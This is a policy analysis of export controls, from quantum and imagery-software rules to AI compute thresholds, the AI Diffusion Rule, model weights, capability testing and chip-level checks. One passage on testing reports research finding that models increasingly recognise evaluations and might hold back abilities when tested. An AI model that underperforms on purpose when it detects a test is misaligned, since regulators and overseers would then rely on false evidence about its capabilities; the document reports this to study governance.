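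A control can have permanent effects too. A rival industry won't disappear when the control ends, and foreign customers who have designed a country's parts out of their products may not return. The rules are also hard to remove, as the Wassenaar entry for neural computers shows. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that unrecoverable costs and political inflexibility together often matter more in such models than irreversible environmental damage.

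*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example with both effects. A government can stop a source of pollution by spending $2 billion that it cannot recover. In ten years, the harm from each ton is equally likely to be 50% lower or 50% higher than now. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours acting at once, with a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years and acting only if the harm has grown is better by a further $87 million.

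The answer changes if one of the effects becomes stronger or weaker. If the pollution decays half as fast, acting now is better by $162 million. If the government can recover 90 percent of its money by reversing the policy, acting now is better by $98 million. When Pindyck also let the government choose how far to cut emissions, waiting was better if the first ton cost $4,000 to remove, and acting immediately was better if it cost $1,000.

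In this example, greater uncertainty favours waiting. Pindyck widened the range of possible harm, so that it might vanish or double, but kept the average the same. The advantage of waiting rose to $506 million, because waiting lets the government avoid spending money on a problem that turns out not to exist. Acting now was then worthwhile only if the government could recover more than about 75 percent of the cost. Pindyck chose the figures for illustration, and his example of a polluted lake leaves out the possibility that the target of a control will respond by building its own industry. But the example supports an early control that is cheap and mostly reversible over one that is expensive and permanent.

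Waiting is pointless if nobody learns anything in the meantime, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that information arrives whether or not the authority acts, but export controls affect what officials learn. Licence applications show officials who wants a technology, so they can learn more under a light control than with no control. Under strict secrecy they can learn less than with no control, because researchers stop publishing the results that officials would have used to judge the technology.

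### The temporary list

Being able to reverse a control can matter a lot in the invented example. If ending the control when the technology fails saves 40 percent of the extra cost, the break-even chance falls from about 11 to about 7 percent.

In April 2012, the US Bureau of Industry and Security created a temporary class for items that seem to need export controls but are not yet on any control list. The Commerce Department can add an item if the Defense and State Departments agree that it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control. The classification lasts one year. The Bureau can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed a matching control to the relevant international regime. The head of the Bureau can extend it further only by deciding that this serves national security or foreign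 policy. If the classification expires, the item becomes an ordinary unlisted product again.

The law firm Arent Fox was unimpressed with the rule, writing in the headline of *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs for Emerging Technologies* that it makes it easier for the Bureau to "Control First, Ponder Later".

The Bureau of Industry and Security used the class on 6 January 2020 to control software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial imagery. *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required exporters to have a licence for every country except Canada from that day, and officials decided applications case by case. The rule was already in force while the public had until March to comment on it.

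The government proposed a matching entry to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. But the Arrangement did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited talks in 2021 left too little time for the proposal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The Bureau extended the control twice, to 6 January 2023.

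The control appears to have ended on that date. The Bureau of Industry and Security has to publish any extension in the Federal Register, and its table of temporary items, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, shows no amendment after January 2022. CustomsMobile's copy of the table, checked in June 2026, has the same dates. Both versions still list the software, along with an epoxy that hides components from X-ray imaging, even though the epoxy's control was due to end in November 2016. Exporters can tell only from the dates that these entries have probably expired.

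The expiry date kept the United States from controlling the software indefinitely without its partners, but it is less clear that anyone reviewed the control. When the Bureau explained its two extensions, it cited the Wassenaar timetable and did not discuss whether the software had proved dangerous or whether foreign companies were selling something similar. Officials may have decided the control was unnecessary, or they may have run out of time.

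Three years was probably too short anyway. Evans estimated that up to four years can pass between identifying a new technology and getting other countries to control it. Wassenaar members receive about 60 proposals a year, and contentious ones often take several years. After they agree, the United States takes another eight and a half months on average to change its own list.

### Other ways to keep the choice open

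Evans recommends a sunset clause for every control-list entry on an emerging technology, so that the control ends unless officials renew it. Such entries tend to be loosely worded, and the clause forces officials to review them. Its effect depends on how easily officials can avoid the deadline. Congress put an expiry date in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which authorised most American controls on dual-use goods. After the act lapsed in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep its rules in force until Congress replaced the act in 2018.

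A deadline worked better for encryption, where the government relaxed its rules as the two-year permission for 56-bit exports expired. An organised industry would have lost sales if officials had done nothing. Nobody with that much influence seems to have depended on the imagery software.

Scheduled reviews have a mixed record. Wassenaar members submit proposals around March, their experts meet from June, and they publish revised lists in December. This has worked in most years, but the missed meeting in 2020 shows that a review that depends on 42 governments can fail for reasons unrelated to the technology. Domestic deadlines slip too, as with the late replacement of the DNA screening framework.

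Reporting duties, such as those in the quantum general licence, let a transfer go ahead while keeping officials informed. Officials can tighten the terms later, knowing who will be affected, but they can't take back knowledge that has already been shared. Reporting therefore suits technologies whose danger is still uncertain better than those where a single leak would matter.

Exemptions for basic research reduce the damage a control does at home. In the United States, a directive adopted by the Reagan administration in 1985 generally keeps fundamental research free of controls. Disputes since then have been about its limits. Foreign researchers may still need a licence for know-how about the "use" of controlled laboratory equipment, defined as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

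In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended changing the "and" in that definition to "and/or". With that change, a foreign student might have needed a licence just to learn how to operate a machine. The inspector general wanted to tell universities and companies only after the change, but the department asked for comments first. It received 310, most of them opposed, and kept the old wording. This review succeeded because it took place before the rule changed, when there was nothing to undo.

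Controls on inputs, such as the limit on dilution refrigerators for quantum computers, apply to products that already exist. Gallagher and colleagues think such controls are feasible where a technology depends on materials or parts from a few sources, but they expect that attempts to deny access to almost pure software will fail. However, input controls may be the hardest of these tools to reverse, because the target knows exactly which part it has to replace.

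### Early or premature

The case for acting early is strongest when a technology consists mostly of knowledge. Anyone can copy a published design or a program, so a later control would prevent almost none of the harm, and *w* is close to zero. Waiting would then amount to never controlling the technology. Early rules also meet less resistance, since few companies have products to lose. In 2020 the Bureau made a related argument, saying that national security required it to control the imagery software immediately and take comments afterwards.

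Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology*, draw on the history of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI to make a broader case for governing quantum technology while it is still young. One of them is the chief legal officer of the quantum computer company Quantinuum. The governance they describe includes voluntary standards and public consultation, which a government can revise much more easily than a licence requirement, so their argument supports early attention to a technology more than it supports early export controls.

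Critics think early controls often prevent little and cost a lot. Evans thinks a US control should cover only technology that the United States can be sure it will have, and other countries will lack, until its partners have adopted the control. In the formula, this means requiring evidence that *e* will stay high for about four years. By this standard the 2024 entry for quantum computers looks premature, because three months later a Chinese university described a machine similar to Google's best chip. The entry for refrigerators is easier to justify, since a few Western firms dominated that market.

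Some features of quantum computing also make a mistake more likely. The Hinrich Foundation's *Optimizing export controls for critical technologies* (2023) summarises a report in which CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommends light or flexible controls on emerging technologies, especially quantum. Engineers can build quantum computers in several ways, each with its own inputs, so a control may miss some of them. Production is also expensive at this stage, which makes lost customers more costly. CSIS recommends that the government focus on increasing American capacity instead. It also considers quantum sensors closer to military use than quantum computers, which received the more prominent new controls.

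Critics also point out that governments can learn about a technology without restricting it. Evans cites an FBI unit that spent years building informal contacts with biologists, who brought it security concerns, often long before anyone had written a journal article. Researchers would be less willing to come forward if each conversation might lead to a new control. Informal contact costs little and leaves later options open, but it can't stop a determined buyer. Evans accepts that officials may sometimes need export controls as a last resort, and cites their use in 2011 to hold back publication of avian influenza research, but thinks such controls should be extremely temporary.

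## What follows for controls on AI models and computing power?

Officials who restricted quantum computers had to guess whether anyone would ever build a useful one. AI models already work, and companies sell access to them, but officials don't know what the next model will be able to do.

Tests of hacking ability show how quickly AI models can gain an ability they lacked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never got into the hardest network, and an official relying on that result would have recorded the ability as absent. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*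 (2026) that these two newer OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The tests were easier than attacking a real company, because the models ran without their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, models went from first succeeding on the easy network to routinely succeeding on the hardest in less than eight months, about as long as the United States takes to write an agreed Wassenaar change into its own control list. Progress may also be speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

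### Counting operations

Governments have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training, as a proxy for what the model can do. Training compute is roughly the number of chips times their average speed times the length of the run. For example, 29,000 Nvidia H100s running for 100 days at an average of 40 percent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers would perform about 10²⁶ operations.

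*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for controlling compute. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people chips, and operations can be counted. Training data and algorithms are harder to detect, withhold and measure. Researchers had also found that models improve fairly predictably as developers increase compute, data and model size together. Compute is also useful to regulators who don't know what a model will be able to do, because a developer can estimate how much compute training will take before it starts but learns the model's capabilities only afterwards.

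| Instrument | Line (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| Same order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Duties to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force |
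| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Export licence for unpublished model weights | Never enforced, rescinded November 2026 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Safety disclosures and incident reports | In force |

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, presumably because a model trained on DNA and protein sequences can be useful in its field, and perhaps dangerous, at a much smaller size. The 2023 order also covered cloud providers with clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at full speed.

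Only the Diffusion Rule required an export licence above its threshold. The others require developers to report or assess, so a badly placed threshold leads to unnecessary paperwork or a missed report, and the government can correct it later. All of these rules depend on figures that developers supply, and Ansari notes that no government has an independent technical way to check those figures. A developer could also stay under a threshold by training a model on another model's answers, improving an existing model, or splitting a training run between places that report separately.

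### How a line ages

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest runs have passed 10²⁶ operations, and that on the same trend the largest runs of 2030 would use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's. A compute threshold that covered almost no developers when officials set it will soon cover many ordinary models. Officials can raise the threshold, as they did for computers in the 1990s. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. The AI Act allows such changes but has no formula for making them.

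Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so models under the compute threshold become more capable each year, and raising the threshold makes this second problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compared models directly, found a median of about tenfold, but its individual estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and it calls the method quite unreliable.

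Suppose that a capability needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when the White House chose that figure. The table shows what it would take three years later:

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed in October 2026 | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| Twofold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 135 |
| Tenfold | 10²³ | 29 |

The choice between these rows also matters for the controls on rented chips. The remote access rule of November 2026 applies above roughly 758 H100s in one data centre. With a twofold gain, a Chinese company would still need a data centre well above that limit to train the model in 100 days, but with a sixfold gain, one at less than a fifth of the limit would be enough.

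Some evidence supports the smaller gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) could account for a 3,360-fold gain over ten years, where earlier work had estimated 22,000-fold. That is about 2.3-fold a year instead of 2.7. The paper also found that new methods save much less computation on small runs than on large ones. At 10¹⁶ operations, it estimates a gain of perhaps 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold improvement projected from hardware. The runs in the table are millions of times larger than that, but the pattern suggests that the bottom rows exaggerate how small a dangerous run could become. However, this research covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. Developers have since gained a lot from methods that let a finished model reason for longer, and a count of training operations largely leaves those out.

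Using a model is also getting cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster than this average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year.

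These are prices for running models, so they don't show that training has become 13 times cheaper. But they do affect how long a restriction stays effective, because a group that could afford a million questions to a model last year can afford 13 million this year, and a country with few chips gets more out of each one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. By that measure, an export licence on a leading model would delay access to its abilities by about a year, unless developers stopped publishing models.

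### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its most ambitious control on AI in its final week, in January 2025. Earlier rules had restricted chips going to China and to countries where smuggling was likely. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, then exempted or capped most of the trade. It sorted countries into three groups:

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
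|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted | Almost unrestricted |
| Most other countries | Capped | Presumption of denial, with an exception for allied companies' secure sites |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy of the rule in AGORA's database of AI laws, gives the caps in total processing performance (TPP). A country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, or twice that if its government made an agreement with the US government. A single company there could buy 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large cloud companies could exceed the country caps if they met strict security standards, but they had to keep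 at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the allied group and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American ones had to keep at least half in the United States.

The officials expected the most important advances to come from the largest clusters, so they tried to keep those in the United States and allied countries while letting ordinary commercial use spread. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security set limits meant to keep data-centre companies based in the middle group about 12 months behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

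The rule also created the first export control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The new entry, 4E091, covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips under American jurisdiction. Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model weaker than the best published one.

That last exemption was unusually well drafted. The 1990s limits on computer speed became outdated whenever officials were slow to revise them, but this threshold would have risen automatically as open models improved. In effect, the Bureau had built foreign availability into it. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened the American rule by publishing a strong model. Exporters would also have had to work out how many operations it takes to train a model "as capable" as the best open one, a number that changes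 with every new training method. The Bureau offered to settle doubtful cases if a company asked.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, supported the three groups but thought the Biden administration had sorted countries badly, with Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland in the middle group. India would have hit its cap quickly. A smuggler could have claimed 1,700 H100s for each of several shell companies, so they proposed a limit of around 300 instead. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* recommended that the administration reverse or revise the rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that developers might publish their weights to escape the control, and that countries in the middle group might build a modest AI industry of their own, enough to stop depending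 on Washington. The latter is the familiar risk of domestic substitution, here among countries the United States wanted as customers.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce it. In February 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent the White House a final rule for review that would have rescinded parts of the Diffusion Rule, but it withdrew the new rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department had argued that it was only describing how it would use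 its discretion. The Bureau formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the announcement, and confirmed that nobody had ever enforced it.

There is no evidence on whether the caps or the control on weights would have worked, so calling the rule a success or a failure relies on a forecast. One forecast of what would happen without the rule has held up. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted that if Washington restricted only the current smuggling routes, in Malaysia and Thailand, smugglers would move to other parts of Asia or to Latin America. The licence requirements added in November 2026 also cover two more Asian countries and Brazil.

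### Are weights more like software or chips?

Weights are computer files and are very easy to copy. The Bureau thought evasion would be harder to stop for weights than for chips, because anyone with a copy can send it anywhere at once. PGP, an encryption program, spread abroad this way in the 1990s despite the export rules. Later controls can't recover a model once it is published, so there is very little value in waiting to control weights.

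A programmer can learn to write a good cipher from a textbook, but a foreign developer that wants a large AI model has to steal one or train its own, which takes chips. Running a large model for many people also takes a lot of chips, and Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July 2026 because it didn't have enough. A stolen model is therefore most valuable to a government or company that already has large data centres, whereas encryption software was just as useful to someone with one old computer.

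The security rules that came with the Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for model weights would probably have mattered more than the requirement itself. Export licences deal with sales, and developers of closed models don't usually sell their weights. They sell answers over the internet, which the rule allowed. Most foreigners who wanted the weights of a leading closed model would have had to steal them, which a licence requirement wouldn't prevent. The security rules, for example, required companies to monitor how much data left through every connection to the weights, and to lock down any connection through which someone could copy the whole model within six months. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, so a steady leak of 63 kilobytes a second would be enough to copy it in that time.

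Closed weights may have more in common with the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan stole from the Netherlands than with encryption software or chips. Secrecy can work for a time, and it depends mainly on the people who hold the weights. The comparison no longer applies once a developer decides to publish them. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company would have had to meet strict standards to store a closed model in Warsaw but could have published the same model worldwide. The exemption for published models would have been hard to remove because judges in the encryption cases had treated source code as speech.

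### Does compute measure danger?

Gupta and Reddie (2026) reject the belief that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on the computing power that went into it, which they call the "LLM mirage." Their first objection is that many military uses need very little computing power. Ukraine's army runs models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on small computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an H200. A data set of Chinese origin was made for training software to find the radars and missile systems on American and allied destroyers. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would affect neither the Ukrainian models nor the Chinese data set.

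Their second objection is political. The US government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so the number became the aim, and officials could change it whenever other interests pressed them. When the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy but did not discuss any particular misuse. Seven months later, President Trump agreed to allow sales of H200s to China in exchange for a share of the revenue.

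Gupta and Reddie also think that such limits favour rich companies, which can afford the compliance work, and sort countries by alliance rather than by evidence of risk.

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept much of this. Ansari doubts that a fixed line reliably separates dangerous models from safe ones, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, concede that technical thresholds are always imperfect and need regular renegotiation. Defenders favor compute because officials can check it. Small targeting systems are dangerous, but a rule about large general-purpose models cannot stop them. Officials can write separate entries for them, as the Bureau did for satellite-imagery software in 2020.

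The political objection is stronger against the people who used the thresholds than against compute itself. A better definition of "weaponization" would have made the H200 decision more embarrassing, but it would not have weakened China's hold over rare-earth magnets. The definition Gupta and Reddie propose is also very broad, covering any system with an immediate capability to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or to "materially facilitate" it. Most general-purpose models would probably qualify, leaving licensing officers with the problem the Wassenaar drafters had with intrusion software.

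The disagreement is partly about whether dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models. The hacking results suggest that some do, since a leading developer's newest models were the first that could break into the institute's hardest network. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from training compute. If cheaper models gain the same abilities within a year or so, a compute threshold can help officials find the first developers to reach a dangerous ability but not the many who reach it later.

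### Limits based on tests

Gupta and Reddie would replace compute thresholds with regularly updated tests of the abilities that matter for weapons. A limit based on tests would cover a small model that proved dangerous but not a large harmless one. It would also go out of date more slowly, because a model that can break into a given network poses the same threat whether its training took 10²⁶ operations or 10²³. The UK institute's work shows that testers can get clear results for at least one feared use.

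The main drawback of testing is that nobody can test a model before it exists, so tests cannot help an official decide whether to let a shipment of chips leave today. By the time a model fails a safety test, its weights exist and somebody can steal them.

Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists reliable evaluation among the field's unsolved problems. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) used AI agents to examine 19 tests of models' behaviour and 36 tests of their abilities. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model cannot fake a successful break-in, but it might hold back if it recognised the test. A success is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, while a failure is weaker evidence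 that it lacks one. Regulators who cleared models for export because they failed such tests would be relying on the weaker evidence.

Governments could combine the two methods by using compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide what to restrict. The EU's rule works somewhat like this. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", and the developer then has to assess the risks.

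### Access in stages

A developer can also release a model to a few customers first. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so they could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic opened a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

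Staged access is easy to reverse. Anthropic could have cut off a customer at any time, which is impossible once someone has the weights. It also learned how early customers used the model before most people had access. Governments need no new threshold for staged access because the company decides customer by customer, much as DNA companies do.

The company also decides when to stop, and it has a commercial reason to stop early. The restricted period lasted about two months. A seven-month lead over the trend also suggests a limit to what a longer restriction could have achieved, because other developers would have reached the same level by then. The delay is useful only if defenders act during it, and many were slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, with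 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Staged access does not restrict developers who publish their weights.

### Checks built into chips

Some engineers want chips to enforce the limits themselves. Ansari examined 20 such ideas and rated how close each is to working. Some are ready. Cloud companies already record which customers use which chips and for how long, and software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested whether a customer could disguise a training run from this software.

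The more ambitious idea is a chip that counts its own operations and stops when it reaches a licensed amount. In one design, each chip contains 10,000 security blocks that gate its essential circuits. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the transistors in an H100. Aarne and Petrie describe another design, in which a separate processor in a tamper-proof case monitors the AI chip. Such chips could make limits on training compute enforceable after a sale, which export licences cannot do.

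Rival governments would have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the NSA of secretly weakening encryption standards, including DES, and that such weaknesses might be even harder to spot in a chip's physical defences against tampering. They suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor and that the device should lock if the two disagree. Inspectors could also closely examine randomly chosen chips. If someone slipped 1,000 altered chips into production and inspectors examined one chip in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one.

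Such checks would protect better against secret training than against theft. Training a large model illegally would mean tampering with thousands of chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a finished model might require tampering with only one. Reuel and colleagues warn that the same hardware could also let a government watch people who use their chips lawfully.

Time may be the biggest obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own use, and that enough of them would be in service four years after that. If work started now, that would be between 2032 and 2034. The checks work only if nearly all advanced chips come from a few companies that the governments concerned can oversee. Epoch AI expects Chinese replacements for the most advanced lithography machines some time after 2030, so the first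 widely used chips with built-in limits might compete with Chinese chips that have none.
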